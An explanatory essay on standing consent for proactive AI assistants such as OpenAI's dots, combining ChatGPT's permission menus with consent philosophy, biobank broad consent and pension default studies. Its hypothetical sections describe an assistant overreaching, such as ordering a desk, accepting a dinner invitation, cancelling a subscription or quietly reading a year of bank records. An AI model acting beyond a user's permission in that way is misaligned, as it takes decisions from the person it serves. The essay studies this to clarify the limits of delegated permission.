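# Standing consent and when a proactive AI assistant should ask before acting

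## What is standing consent, and what do proactive assistants do with it?

Standing consent is permission that a person gives once, in advance, for a class of future acts. A tenant gives it by telling the landlord's plumber to let himself in whenever something needs fixing, so the plumber doesn't have to call about each repair. Standing consent has become a practical matter in computing because of proactive assistants, which are AI systems that start tasks for their users without being asked to do those tasks. Such an assistant might find a cancellation notice from the railway at six in the morning and rebook the journey before its user wakes up, unlike a chatbot that looks up train times only when someone asks.

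A proactive assistant acts on a general permission the user gave earlier, often by choosing a single option in a settings menu, rather than on a specific request. It is hard to know which actions that permission covers.

Suppose a user, Priya, tells her assistant in March that it may keep her calendar tidy. If it moves a meeting in June because of that permission, it is relying on standing consent. Specific consent is permission for one described act, given just before the act, as when the assistant shows Priya an email to her dentist and she presses "send". Blanket consent is permission with no stated limits on the acts it covers, as when Priya says "handle my paperwork and everything else however you see fit". Most standing consent is narrower than blanket consent because it has limits, though these are often vague.

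The scope of a permission is the set of acts it covers. "Keep my calendar tidy" covers moving a meeting but not ordering a desk. Overreach is an act by the assistant outside the scope of the user's permission. Ordering the desk would be overreach even if Priya needed a desk and liked the one that arrived. A check-in is any time the assistant consults or informs the user, whether through a question, a plan for approval, a batch of proposals or a report afterwards. A Friday evening message listing the four meetings the assistant moved that week is a check-in, even though it contains no question.

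### Access, permission and instruction

Access, permission and instruction are easy to confuse. The assistant has access once Priya has connected her mailbox, because it can then send email. It has permission if she has agreed to let it send email, and an instruction if she has told it to send a particular email.

OpenAI's ChatGPT settings separate access from permission. According to OpenAI's help page *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, permissions control how ChatGPT uses an app once access is available. They do not connect or disconnect accounts. A user who switches from a loose setting to a strict one therefore limits what ChatGPT is allowed to do with her mailbox, but ChatGPT still has the same access to it. To remove that access, she has to disconnect the account, and her email provider may have a separate control for unlinking it.

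A request to an ordinary chatbot usually brings permission with it. If Priya types "email the plumber and say Tuesday is fine", nobody needs to check her settings to find out whether she agreed to that email. A proactive assistant has access and a permission, but nobody asked for the specific thing it is about to do. It has to infer from the permission everything a request would have settled (which email, to whom, saying what, and when), and a permission chosen from a menu contains very little of that information.

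OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes the company's always-on assistants, called dots, as working from goals that users give them, within limits that users set. A goal is a loose kind of instruction. "Keep my household costs down" gives an assistant a reason to look for subscriptions that Priya no longer uses, but it does not imply that she has agreed to let the assistant cancel them. A user can also tie an instruction to an event. For example, ChatGPT can follow a channel in Slack, the workplace chat program, and respond to new messages there. OpenAI tells users to describe both the activity to follow and what ChatGPT should do about it, which conveys much more than a menu setting does.

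### What the products offer in late 2026

Assistants that act unprompted reached ordinary subscribers only in the last months of 2026. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a forerunner, a feature that researched topics from a user's chats, feedback and connected apps, such as a calendar, and delivered updates without being asked. Dots, which OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, also carry out tasks.

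OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls a dot a "proactive assistant". *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), published on the day of the launch, reports that each dot works on its own cloud computer with a web browser and connects to over 4,000 apps through plugins. While the user is busy elsewhere, the dot reads through the connected apps for something useful to do. OpenAI calls this proactive research and limits it to read-only tools. In this mode, according to KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT’s Dots Reach Plus and the UK*, a dot cannot send emails, change anything in the user's apps, or control a computer or browser.

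Most of OpenAI's own examples include a check-in between finding something and acting on it. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, relays one about an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. The dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. In a demonstration that Keverenge describes, a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar, and suggests two deliveries with prices. After the user picks one, the dot pulls up the order details and waits for approval again. Reynar notes that dots inside OpenAI do start investigating a software bug as soon as somebody mentions it in Slack, though investigating is mostly reading.

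Users can set up a feature called Custom Rules to require approval for particular actions or block them. These are standing rules, which set in advance whether a kind of action is allowed, requires approval or is forbidden. For instance, a user might let a dot draft emails but require it to always check before sending them. Tools for professionals have similar rules. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, part of the documentation for its software development platform, describes three modes, "Always Allow", "Always Ask" and "Always Deny", which an administrator can apply to tools that read, write or delete.

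Users must carry out a few steps themselves, whatever the rules. KBY Technologies reports that OpenAI has the dot hand control back to the user for changing a password or moving money. A dot can, however, pay at a shop's checkout through ChatGPT Wallet once the user approves the purchase. Wallet gives the dot a substitute payment credential, which hides the real card details from both the dot and the shop. OpenAI's *Release notes* caution that approval alone does not confirm an order, and that the buyer should look for the merchant's confirmation.

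On 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended dots to subscribers on ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month in the United States. Until then the cheapest personal plan with dots was Pro, at $100 a month or more. The company also opened them to personal subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), a reporter and by her own account a long-standing sceptic about agents, describes clicking the Dots tab on her phone more or less at random and going through the setup. Notifications about things the dot had spotted then began to arrive without any further input from her. She was delighted with them, but the dot had started reading before she told it anything about what she wanted from it.

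Meta launched a similar agent, Muse, a few weeks before dots, also meant to act across a user's apps and services. Muse is free, so people who have never paid for an AI product can now give one standing permission.

ChatGPT's permissions for connected apps deserve a closer look, because they show what a standing consent consists of when a company has to put it on a menu. OpenAI lists four levels:

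- "Always ask": ChatGPT asks before reading information from an app or changing anything in it.
- "Allow read actions": it reads without asking, and asks before making changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions": it approves low-risk actions automatically, while higher-risk ones may need confirmation or meet a refusal.
- "Allow all actions": it performs any supported action without further prompts.

OpenAI warns that the last level "carries elevated risk" and leaves it off the standard menu for the whole account. It may still be available for a single app or connected account.

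OpenAI says some actions may need a further check, namely those that could have effects in another service, reveal sensitive information or prove hard to reverse. Its examples are sending messages and invitations to other people; creating, changing or deleting files or records; changing security, sharing, access or account settings; making purchases and other payments; and disclosing sensitive details, such as those about a person's health, money or identity. Most of what anybody does with a calendar is editing records, so if every action on the list needed confirmation, "Allow low-risk actions" would permit little beyond reading. OpenAI says only that these actions *may* need review, so the software presumably allows many of them without it, but a user can't tell from the list which ones.

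Users can also give standing consent when ChatGPT stops to ask for approval. It shows a card with the app and the proposed action, and the card can offer more choices than yes and no. "Allow once" is specific consent, limited to the action on the card. "Allow low-risk actions" approves that action and future low-risk actions through the same connected account. "Always allow" goes further and covers supported future actions without repeated prompts, but OpenAI offers it only for some personal accounts and not for actions that require additional safety review. OpenAI advises users to review the app, the account and the proposed action before they approve. This is sound advice for the action on the card, but users can't review the future actions that the broader options also approve.

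### Priya's six actions

Suppose now that Priya has connected her email, her calendar, her bank account and a payment card to a proactive assistant with a menu like ChatGPT's, and has chosen "Allow low-risk actions". She connected each of them for a sensible reason. KBY Technologies argue that the main danger with these products is permissions that grow quietly, each connection looking harmless on its own, and Priya's setup is a fair example of how that happens. On an ordinary day her assistant could do six things:

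1. move a reminder that clashes with a meeting;
2. draft a reply to a plumber;
3. accept a dinner invitation for her;
4. renew her insurance for $340;
5. cancel a $12 subscription that she does not use;
6. read her bank transactions to find such subscriptions.

The assistant has the access it needs to take all of these actions, though she hasn't instructed it to take any of them. Whether it has permission depends on what "low-risk" means.

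The assistant should clearly ask before buying the insurance, since purchases are on OpenAI's list and Priya would expect a question. It is nearly as clear that it can create the reminder and the draft without asking. Both involve creating or editing a record, so someone reading the list literally might hesitate, but Priya can undo either in seconds and nobody else will know.

The other three are harder. Accepting the invitation commits her evening and gives her host an answer in her name, even though it costs nothing and she could back out later. An assistant that measured risk in dollars would accept without asking. Cancelling the $12 subscription saves her money, but she could lose more than that if she is on an old price that the company no longer offers or has photographs stored there.

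Reading the bank transactions is last on the list but happens first, because the assistant cannot find the unused subscription without them. OpenAI's help pages for *ChatGPT* list such a feature, which connects financial accounts in the United States to review spending, balances and subscriptions. Reading changes nothing, and it is the first thing ChatGPT's menu allows without asking when a user moves off "Always ask", so Priya's looser setting would normally allow it without a prompt. But a year of transactions can show which clinic she visits, whom she lends money to and what she gives to her church. Of the six acts, this may be the one she would most have wanted to know about beforehand, yet a menu that requires less permission for reading than for writing gives the assistant no reason to mention it.

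If the assistant asked about everything, it would avoid all these judgments, but Priya would get six questions a day, or about 2,200 a year. Several of the six would take her as long to read as the task would take her to do. The problem is larger with software agents, which act far more often. OpenAI has published an illustrative snapshot of its own staff's use of Codex, its programming agent. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent works freely. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody. An automatic reviewer examined them instead and rejected 7, and only 3 ended with a question to the user. Those figures come from programming, where much of what leaves the sandbox is routine network traffic, and OpenAI cautions that the ratios vary with the use. Users might also have refused some of the 713 actions that the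 reviewer approved. Even so, a person who had to answer all 720 prompts would have said yes to nearly all of them.

The assistant could instead ask about nothing. Priya would have a quiet day, but her one click would count as consent to six decisions she had not made herself. They would affect her calendar, her plumber, her Saturday evening, $340, a subscription and the privacy of her bank account. When she clicked, the invitation had not arrived and the insurer had not quoted a price.

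## Can someone agree now to acts they have not yet heard of?

Priya's click covers the dinner and the insurance only if people can permit acts they know nothing specific about. Philosophers have debated this mainly with examples from medicine, sex and borrowed property. Biobanks, which store human tissue for research, have had to choose a working answer.

Consent makes an act permissible that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. Driving off in Priya's car would normally be theft, but a friend who has her consent is borrowing it. She keeps all her rights over the car. As Manson explains in *The Scope of Consent* (2017), she has only made a limited exception to them, for one person and one kind of act, so the friend may not pass the car on to his brother or take her bicycle.

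A yes has this effect only if the person is competent to decide and does so voluntarily. She must also understand what she is authorising, which *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* treats as a separate requirement. Finally, she must do something that counts as consenting, and philosophers disagree about whether she can do this entirely in her head.

Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is just an attitude, which a person can have without telling anyone. Their view's main support is the argument that if consent matters because it lets people set their own moral boundaries, they control those boundaries best when they need only make up their minds. Philosophers on the other side argue that consent is like a promise, which isn't binding if someone makes it only in her head, so permission given that way shouldn't release others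 from their duties. Tom Dougherty imagines an owner who is privately happy for others to use their car but has never said so. If a joyrider breaks in and takes it, it seems odd to say that he had consent. A defender of the mental view can reply that the joyrider wronged nobody but is still blameworthy, like someone who flips a light switch in the false belief that it will set off a bomb. That reply is coherent, but it is little use to Priya's assistant, which can learn her attitudes only from what she says and does.

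Priya is a competent adult, nobody forced her, and she showed her agreement by clicking. The difficulty with standing consent is how much she knew. She knew she was agreeing to a class of acts, "low-risk actions", but knew nothing about the particular acts in it.

### Can consent be general?

No one can know everything about an act before consenting to it. Onora O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), points out that people consent to an act under some description, and that one can always add more detail to a description. A patient who consents to a blood test doesn't know the angle of the needle. Manson concludes that "All consent is 'broad' consent". Someone who lends a camera doesn't know what pictures the borrower will take, and the borrower doesn't need to ask before taking each one. The permission still has limits, just as a request for five red apples leaves open which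 apples but rules out green ones.

O'Neill also makes a point that is much less favorable to standing consent. A person can consent to one thing without consenting to what it implies, because she may not see the implication. Her example is Alder Hey, the Liverpool hospital where some parents agreed to the removal of tissue from their dead children and later objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. Organs are made of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were logically right. In an earlier paper, *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), she infers that people really consent to rather little, so consent can justify rather little. If so, agreeing to "low-risk actions" might not permit any particular action.

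Manson avoids this result by separating what people agree to from what they permit. Suppose a nurse takes blood with a syringe made in Scotland. The patient didn't know where the syringe came from, so she never agreed to a Scottish one, yet the nurse did nothing without permission. Manson's explanation is that people need permission to puncture someone else's skin but not to use a Scottish object, so the patient has to know about the part of the act that would wrong her without her consent. He rejects the alternative explanation that the origin is irrelevant because she would have decided the same way had she known, since people often regret a consent on learning more, and the consent was still valid.

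This gives a usable test for Priya's six actions. When her assistant moves a reminder, she doesn't need to know which server will process the change, because that detail needs no permission of its own. Answering an invitation in her name, spending her money and reading her bank records do need their own permission. A general permission covers acts with these features only if it describes the features in some way. The test also fits Alder Hey, where parents had a separate claim to decide whether their child's organs were kept.

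Not wanting to decide each case is also a good reason to consent in general terms. Some tissue donors, for example, want to support medical research and let others choose the studies. Bruns and Winkler (2024) argue in *Dynamic consent* that anyone who calls broad consent too uninformed to be valid must either refuse these donors' offer or burden them with details they never asked for. Similarly, Priya enabled her assistant partly to stop thinking about reminders, and if she has to examine each one, she hasn't delegated that work.

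Sceptics object that someone who agrees in advance to acts she has not heard of has not permitted them, but has only decided to trust the agent. Trust is an expectation about how somebody will behave, and it can be reasonable without being a permission. Priya may trust her neighbour completely, for example, without ever having given him permission to walk into her house. If a user knows only that the assistant will choose the future acts, it is hard to say what she has permitted.

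Nielsen and Kongsholm (2022), in *Blanket Consent and Trust in the Biobanking Context*, give the example of Amy, who lets Ben borrow her shovel whenever she isn't using it. She doesn't know what he will dig, and he has more chances to misuse the shovel than if he had to ask each time, but in their view this doesn't make her consent more dubious. They add that researchers may ask for blanket consent only if robust institutional oversight makes the donors' trust justified. Kongsholm and Kappel, in *Is consent based on trust morally inferior to consent based on information?*, note that many research participants who receive detailed information don't use it and consent on trust anyway, so the two kinds of consent are closer in practice than the objection implies.

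The shovel example works partly because Ben can do only so much with a shovel. An assistant can do far more with a mailbox, a bank account and a payment card, so the wording of the permission has to set the limits. The objection is strong against a permission as vague as "handle everything else however you see fit".

### What she meant and what she said

Suppose Priya took "low-risk" to mean anything that stays between her and the assistant, while the assistant took it to mean anything that costs nothing. They would disagree about whether the dinner invitation was low-risk. Does her consent cover what she intended or what she communicated?

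Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* argues against relying on intention alone, since public meaning takes precedence when the two conflict. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* illustrates the argument with the owner of a summer house who tells a guest, "Please, bring your dog!", believing that the dog, a Labrador, is a golden retriever. The owner never intended to admit a Labrador, and may even have privately wanted to keep Labradors out, but the guest may surely bring the dog.

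Dougherty doesn't conclude that the words settle everything. The book proposes a Due Diligence Principle, which Ichikawa (2022) quotes in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*. Put in terms of the example, an act falls within the scope of Priya's consent at the time of acting if and only if:

1. she is giving consent or has given it earlier, and has not revoked it;
2. the reliable evidence available to the assistant sufficiently supports the interpretation that she intends her consent to apply to this act;
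3. the evidence it would have after making the enquiries it ought to make also sufficiently supports that interpretation.

How much evidence the assistant needs depends on the stakes. If it misreads Priya about a reminder, she loses a few seconds, so her click is enough. Misreading her about the dinner commits her evening and involves her host. Since the assistant could clear up the doubt with one short question, it can't use her unclear wishes as an excuse. The principle also applies to the evidence available when the assistant acts, so it has to interpret a click in March in light of what it knows in June. If Priya has since written to a friend that she is avoiding dinners, the assistant has to take that into account.

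Woodard objects that Dougherty's principle is very hard to apply, because it relies on an undefined notion of what people must reasonably accept as evidence and requires them to weigh conventions, past dealings, personality and the burden of enquiry. Ichikawa's objection is more fundamental. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and the doctor is unsure whether the patient understood. By Dougherty's principle, the patient has not yet consented. If the doctor then looks into how the patient usually speaks and becomes confident, the patient has consented, without having done anything in the meantime. Ichikawa thinks it more natural to say that the patient consented all along and that the doctor had a separate duty to check.

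Ichikawa's version seems better, and it affects how one describes the assistant's mistakes. If Priya meant to let the assistant accept invitations, accepting one without checking is careless but not an overreach. If she didn't, it is both. On either view, the assistant should have asked. This resembles the test in agency law, which is what an agent could reasonably believe.

The person who consents is partly responsible for saying what matters to her. Manson imagines a patient with a phobia of Scottish objects, who can make the syringe's origin matter by saying so. If she could easily have spoken but didn't, those who think consent requires communication will say that the nurse did not wrong her. But this assumes that she had a chance to speak, and Priya chose from a menu of four options with no space to add "except anything involving my sister". Custom rules like those OpenAI's dots have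 would let her add that exception, provided she thought of her sister at the time.

### Silence, and "she would have said yes"

An assistant without clear permission might fall back on something that resembles it, such as tacit consent, which is actual consent that a person gives by staying silent. The political philosopher A. John Simmons wrote about tacit consent in the 1970s to examine whether citizens consent to their governments. In his example, a board consents to a compulsory meeting when the chairman announces it, asks for objections and hears none. Simmons held that silence counts as consent only if people know that consent is in question, have a reasonable and clearly limited time to object, can object easily, and would not face severe consequences for objecting.

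Few of Priya's silences would count as consent. She says nothing about the insurance because she doesn't know that the assistant is about to renew it. O'Neill warns that silence can equally reflect idleness, cynicism, fear or a failure to notice. It can also reflect inertia. Priya's silence comes closer to consent if she has seen a message reading "I'll cancel this subscription on Friday unless you object".

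Hypothetical consent is what a person would have agreed to if somebody had asked, so she never actually gives it. An assistant that has read years of Priya's email may be very good at predicting what she would agree to, and asking her might then seem pointless.

But the power to consent has an effect only when somebody uses it. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares appealing to hypothetical consent with telling a thirsty person that there would have been water under other conditions. He also cites the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Even if you correctly predict that he would say yes, you wrong him by relying on that prediction. Priya may likewise want to accept her friend's dinner invitation herself, even though she would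 certainly say yes.

The best reply comes from Enoch himself, who argues that consent protects two things. One is what he calls non-alienation, meaning that a person's life goes according to her own deep commitments, and the other is sovereignty, meaning that she has the last word. Suppose two unconscious patients need blood, and one would have agreed to a transfusion while the other belongs to a faith that forbids it. Neither has consented or refused, but most people think the doctor has more reason to hesitate over the second patient, and what that patient would have said explains why. So hypothetical consent can matter to non-alienation, but it can't replace sovereignty. If Enoch asks his daughter for the salt and she keeps it from him for his health, she overrides a decision that was his to make, even if he would have decided differently under other conditions.

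In Priya's case, the reply is that she hardly cares about having the last word on most of her paperwork. She wants her calendar and bills handled as she would have handled them, and a good enough prediction achieves that. The reply is even more persuasive when she can't be reached, as when a train is cancelled while she sleeps. It justifies some acts without permission, or at least makes them smaller wrongs. But it doesn't turn the prediction into her permission, and it leaves open which decisions she wants to keep for herself. The assistant could guess that too, but Priya can tell it in advance, which is a form of standing consent.

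### Broad consent for stored tissue

A blood sample donated today may be useful in twenty years for a study nobody has thought of yet. Contacting every donor again is expensive, and some will have died. Many biobanks therefore ask once for broad consent, which covers certain kinds of future research and can be withdrawn. Researchers often also call this blanket consent, although it has limits.

American research rules show what people can be told before anyone knows the details of future studies. The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, has let researchers seek broad consent to use identifiable samples and data since its revised version came into general force in January 2019. Researchers must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit the studies that follow. They must also tell donors what they might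 share, with what kinds of institution and for how long. If they don't plan to inform donors about individual studies, they must say so and add that donors might have refused some of them. Users learn much less about what they are giving up from ChatGPT's warning that "Allow all actions" carries elevated risk.

An ethics committee then reviews each new study, which partly makes up for the donor not getting to decide on it. In *Patients' decision to contribute to a biobank*, the rationale for this model is that donors can make a reasonable decision based on general information because other safeguards are in place. Priya has no independent committee. Her closest equivalent is an automatic reviewer like the one that checks Codex, but the company that makes the agent also runs the reviewer.

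Broadly worded consent has caused problems before. *The moral concerns of biobank donors* recounts how researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai tribe for work on diabetes, with a consent designed to cover any "behavioral/medical" research. The tribe later discovered that scientists had also used the samples to study, among other things, schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. The wording arguably covered those studies, but the donors had been thinking about diabetes. In Norway, some people left a biobank called HUNT because its researchers could not tell them what the samples were for. *If you give them your little finger* quotes one of them as saying of the researchers' use of the blood that "they've just got a licence".

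The main alternative to broad consent is dynamic consent, in which donors receive a request through a website or app for each new study. Bruns and Winkler argue that dynamic consent does not respect autonomy any better. They imagine a donor, Melvin, who rejects a study on a whim, by accident, or because its leader is a woman, and they deny that researchers owe respect to every such choice. This is their weaker argument, because consent is discretionary, as Manson stresses, and people may refuse the use of their own bodies and property for bad reasons or none. Their stronger argument is that wanting to know about each study is different from wanting to approve it. A biobank can keep donors informed under broad consent and let them withdraw if they dislike what they hear. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* recommends almost exactly this, with the option of withdrawing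 from single studies.

Donors seem to dislike both extremes, blanket consent and separate consent for each study. In 2014, De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues surveyed 1,599 Americans for *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent for Donations* (2016). The survey's "blanket consent" included review by a committee.

| Policy | Unacceptable | Worst of the five |
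|---|---|---|
| Blanket consent | 44% | 38% |
| Blanket consent with a caution about moral concerns | 28% | 4% |
| Blanket consent with information on projects and an option to withdraw | 29% | 6% |
| Blanket consent with limits the donor chooses | 35% | 7% |
| Separate consent for each study | 43% | 45% |

The same survey shows how a description can hide what matters to people. About a third of respondents were unwilling to give blanket consent when first asked, but about half were unwilling when the question mentioned that the samples might help to develop safer abortion methods. Surveys elsewhere have found different overall preferences. In Canada, Joly, Dalpé and colleagues (2015) found in *Fair Shares and Sharing Fairly* that over half of respondents preferred to give a single general consent.

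Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, looked at real rather than hypothetical choices by 18,212 Australians in a genetic screening project. Participants could answer ten optional questions about later uses of their data, and 23.5% did so. The rest gave broad consent, but most of them never opened the page with the questions. Among 86 people who saw the page as part of enrolment, 87% answered. Of all those who made choices, 78% would share with universities and only 34% with commercial organisations, and 57.5% wanted to hear about every use. People who seek out such a page may be more cautious than average. Even so, many of the broad consents probably came from people who would have set limits if asked directly.

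### When she changes her mind

Standing consent lets an earlier decision govern a later time, when the person may want something else. One medical arrangement of this kind is the advance directive, in which a person states which treatments she would accept or refuse if she could no longer decide. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that doctors should follow such a directive even if she now has dementia, seems content and would be harmed by it, because it expresses her considered view of her whole life. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that carers should attend to the patient's present interests, which may have little to do with plans she no longer remembers.

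A Ulysses contract goes further. It is named after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. Someone with bipolar disorder might use one to ask her doctors to treat her in her next manic episode even if she objects at the time. She has been through earlier episodes, so she knows what she will say. Supporters see this as a way for her to govern herself. Critics worry that doctors will override a refusal that deserves respect, particularly if they misjudge when she has lost the capacity to decide.

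Both arrangements have force because someone has lost capacity, and Priya hasn't. If she tells the assistant in March to cancel unused subscriptions and in June to leave one alone, the assistant should leave it alone, even if that is wasteful by her March standards. Enoch reaches a similar conclusion about a believer who, awake and facing death, asks for a transfusion that his faith forbids. He thinks it's clear that the doctors should give it, possibly because the decision is the believer's to make. Priya could still ask for a mild form of self-binding, such as a day's delay on purchases after midnight, which would leave the final decision to her in the morning.

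### Conditions for a valid general permission

Most of these authors could accept that a general permission covers an act when:

- the person was competent and free to refuse, and knew what kinds of act she was permitting, including any feature that would need permission by itself;
- she had a practical way to add limits of her own;
- the evidence supports reading her as having meant this act, and would still do so after any question that was worth asking;
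- she can find out what the agent does, or someone independent checks it for her;
- she can withdraw the permission, and a competent refusal now defeats an earlier yes.

O'Neill gives special weight to information that people can extend as far as they like and to consent that they can take back. She admits that taking consent back has limits, since a removed appendix cannot be put back. Priya can restore a reminder or delete a draft, and "low-risk" describes both well enough, so her click covers them. It doesn't cover the insurance. It also doesn't cover the dinner or cancelling the subscription, because she could not tell from "low-risk" that the assistant might answer for her or end contracts. She can stop the assistant from reading any more of the bank records, but it will already have read a year's worth.

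## Does leaving a default setting alone count as agreeing to it?

Unlike Priya, who at least clicked something, many people install an assistant, skip the settings and live with the default, which is what the company has chosen for users who make no choice of their own. A company that treats its default as the user's standing consent assumes that people who leave it alone agree with it.

Some people who leave a default setting alone agree with it. Others keep it out of inertia, the tendency to stay with the current arrangement whether or not one prefers it. Workplace pensions offer good evidence on how agreement and inertia combine, because employers have changed what happens to employees who do nothing while keeping the available choices almost the same.

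### Same choices, different default

In April 1998 a large American health care and insurance company began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k) plan, a retirement account that people pay into from their wages. Until then, employees who wanted to join had to fill in a form or phone the plan's administrator, choose a contribution rate and pick funds. The new default was to contribute 3% of pay, all of it to a money market fund, a cautious investment with low returns. Employees could decline to enroll, and those enrolled could change the rate or the fund, or leave, at any time.

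In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) compared people hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after. After 3 to 15 months at the company, 37% of the earlier group had joined the plan, compared with 86% of the later group. The company had also dropped the one-year wait before new staff could join, but that seems to have mattered little, because among people who had to sign up themselves, participation after 15 to 27 months was about 49% with or without the wait.

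By these figures, 37 of every 100 new employees join the savings plan when joining takes effort, and 14 stay out when staying out takes effort. If the two groups wanted similar things, the remaining 49 or so end up with whichever default the company sets. An employer who treated silence as agreement would have concluded in 1998 that most new staff preferred not to save, and in 1999 that most preferred to save.

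Many employees also kept the default contribution rate and fund. In the later group, 61% of employees were contributing exactly 3% to the default fund, a combination that only 1% of earlier employees had. Some of them would probably have saved more if the company had not enrolled them automatically. Madrian and Shea calculated that if the default had only drawn in people who would otherwise have saved nothing, about 53% of the new employees would have been contributing 3%, but 65% were. The extra 12% seem to be people who would have joined anyway and picked another rate. Before the change, three-quarters of participants picked 6% or more.

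Britain has done the same thing nationally. Since 2012, the law has brought in automatic enrolment in workplace pensions for employees between 22 and State Pension age who earn over £10,000 a year. The number of eligible savers rose from 10.7 million beforehand to 21.7 million in 2024 (Actuarial Post, *Auto enrolment nets 800K more savers but challenges remain*). Participation had reached 88% by 2020 (William-Smith, 2021, *DWP: 88% of eligible workers enrolled in workplace schemes*) and has barely moved since. In 2025, 22.6 million eligible people were saving, or 90%, and about 11–12% of those who had newly started saving actively opted out, according to Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher*, which reports the main figures from the latest Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) release, *Workplace pension participation and savings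 trends* (2026). A year earlier, DWP's *Workplace pension participation and savings trends of eligible employees* (2025) had put opt-outs at 8–10%, with under 1% of savers stopping in any quarter.

Nearly nine people in ten stay in, but the opt-out rates don't show how many of them approve, because some stay after noticing that it earns them money and others haven't noticed anything. DWP's *Workplace pension participation and savings trends statistics* sets out the minimum contribution as 8% of qualifying earnings, of which the employee pays 4%, the employer pays 3% and 1% comes from tax relief. An employee who opts out to keep her own 4% therefore usually gives up another 4%.

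Danish tax records show that many people leave their pension contributions alone even when the terms change. In *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowdout in Retirement Savings Accounts*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2012) used 41 million savings observations to follow, among others, workers who moved to an employer that paid more into their pension. These workers could have offset the increase by paying in less themselves, but most changed nothing. Total saving rose by about 0.8 kroner for every extra krone from the employer. The result was the same for people who had moved because of a mass layoff, so it wasn't just due to keen savers choosing generous employers. When the government cut the tax subsidy for one kind of pension account in 1999, only 19% of the affected contributors reacted.

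Chetty and colleagues conclude that about 85% of people are "passive savers". The label describes people's behavior, and the researchers deliberately left the reasons for it open in their model. So the 85% figure doesn't measure how many Danes agreed with their pension arrangements or how many would have objected.

### Why people stay where they are

At least five explanations are available, and silence means something different under each.

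| Cause | The person's situation | Does her silence express a wish? |
|---|---|---|
| Procrastination | She means to change the setting, but not today | No, she wants something else |
| Inattention | She has forgotten the setting or never knew about it | No, she has no view of it to express |
| Effort | Changing it, or working out what she would prefer, takes more time than she can spare | Weakly: any dislike is smaller than the effort |
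| Default as advice | She assumes that whoever chose it knows best | Yes, a wish to follow advice, which may be bad |
| Indifference | She doesn't mind either way | She accepts it, and would accept the alternative too |

Madrian and Shea found signs of two of these. Among automatically enrolled employees, the share of participants who kept both the default 3% contribution and the default money market fund fell from 92% to 57% over the first 15 months of employment. This suggests that many had been putting off a decision rather than staying because they liked the defaults. About 15% of employees opted out of the plan altogether, but they did so in their first month, and participation then held steady. Many employees were apparently content to be in the plan but not with its default terms.

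The evidence that people treat a default as advice comes from employees hired too early to be enrolled automatically. Those who joined the plan before the change in April 1998 seldom chose the money market fund, which became the default for new hires. Employees who joined after the change still had to choose for themselves, but they were much more likely to choose that fund. Because the default didn't apply to them, the most likely explanation is that they took it as the company's recommendation.

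A field experiment can better separate the causes of default effects. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports an experiment with 949 employees of Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. A lottery decided whether 0% or 5% of each person's salary would go into a new savings account by default, and whether their contributions would earn no bonus, a 25% bonus or a 50% bonus. After two months, employees with the 5% default were 40 percentage points more likely to be contributing than those with the 0% default. Offering the 50% bonus had about the same effect.

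Blumenstock and colleagues then considered possible causes. Employees could hardly have taken the default as advice, since they knew an open lottery had set it. They also did not think 5% was the right amount, as only 6 of 472 actively chose it and most of those who opted in chose the maximum of 10%. Switching took very little effort, because employees could do it by texting the personnel department. Inattention explained little, since text reminders produced no significant switching and only 22 people changed their contribution on the first payday.

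Only a financial consultation worked, and the part most closely linked to switching helped employees calculate what they would save at different rates. Employees who gave extra weight to the present over the future in separate tests were also more likely to stay at their default. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that people stay mainly because working out what they want takes mental effort and they habitually postpone it. Their five candidate explanations did not include indifference. Some employees who never switched may not have cared, but those who switched after getting help with the calculations were not indifferent.

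A meta-analysis by Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson (2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. On average, a default shifted choices by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is a lot. A few studies found no significant effect, and two found a negative one. The effect was stronger where people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had. Defaults can work without giving advice, as the Afghan experiment shows, but the meta-analysis suggests that they work better when people take them as advice. Someone who has just installed her first proactive assistant has little else to go on, so she seems especially likely to assume that the company picked a sensible setting.

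The end of the Afghan study complicates the comparison between silence and a "real" preference, because the default changed what employees chose when they were asked. After six months, the researchers removed the bonuses and had every employee decide whether to continue. In all, 45% continued, and participation was 25% higher among those the lottery had enrolled by default. A company therefore can't fully defend its default by pointing out that users say they like it a year later, since living with it may have made them like it.

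### Making people choose

An employer can also require an active choice, in which people must state a preference and no default applies. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) describes an American financial company that did this by accident. Until late 1997, the forms given to new employees included one asking whether they wanted to join the 401(k) plan. They had to return it within 30 days, and only 5% failed to. The company then switched to a telephone system, and employees who wanted to join had to call. Nobody at the company expected the change to affect who saved.

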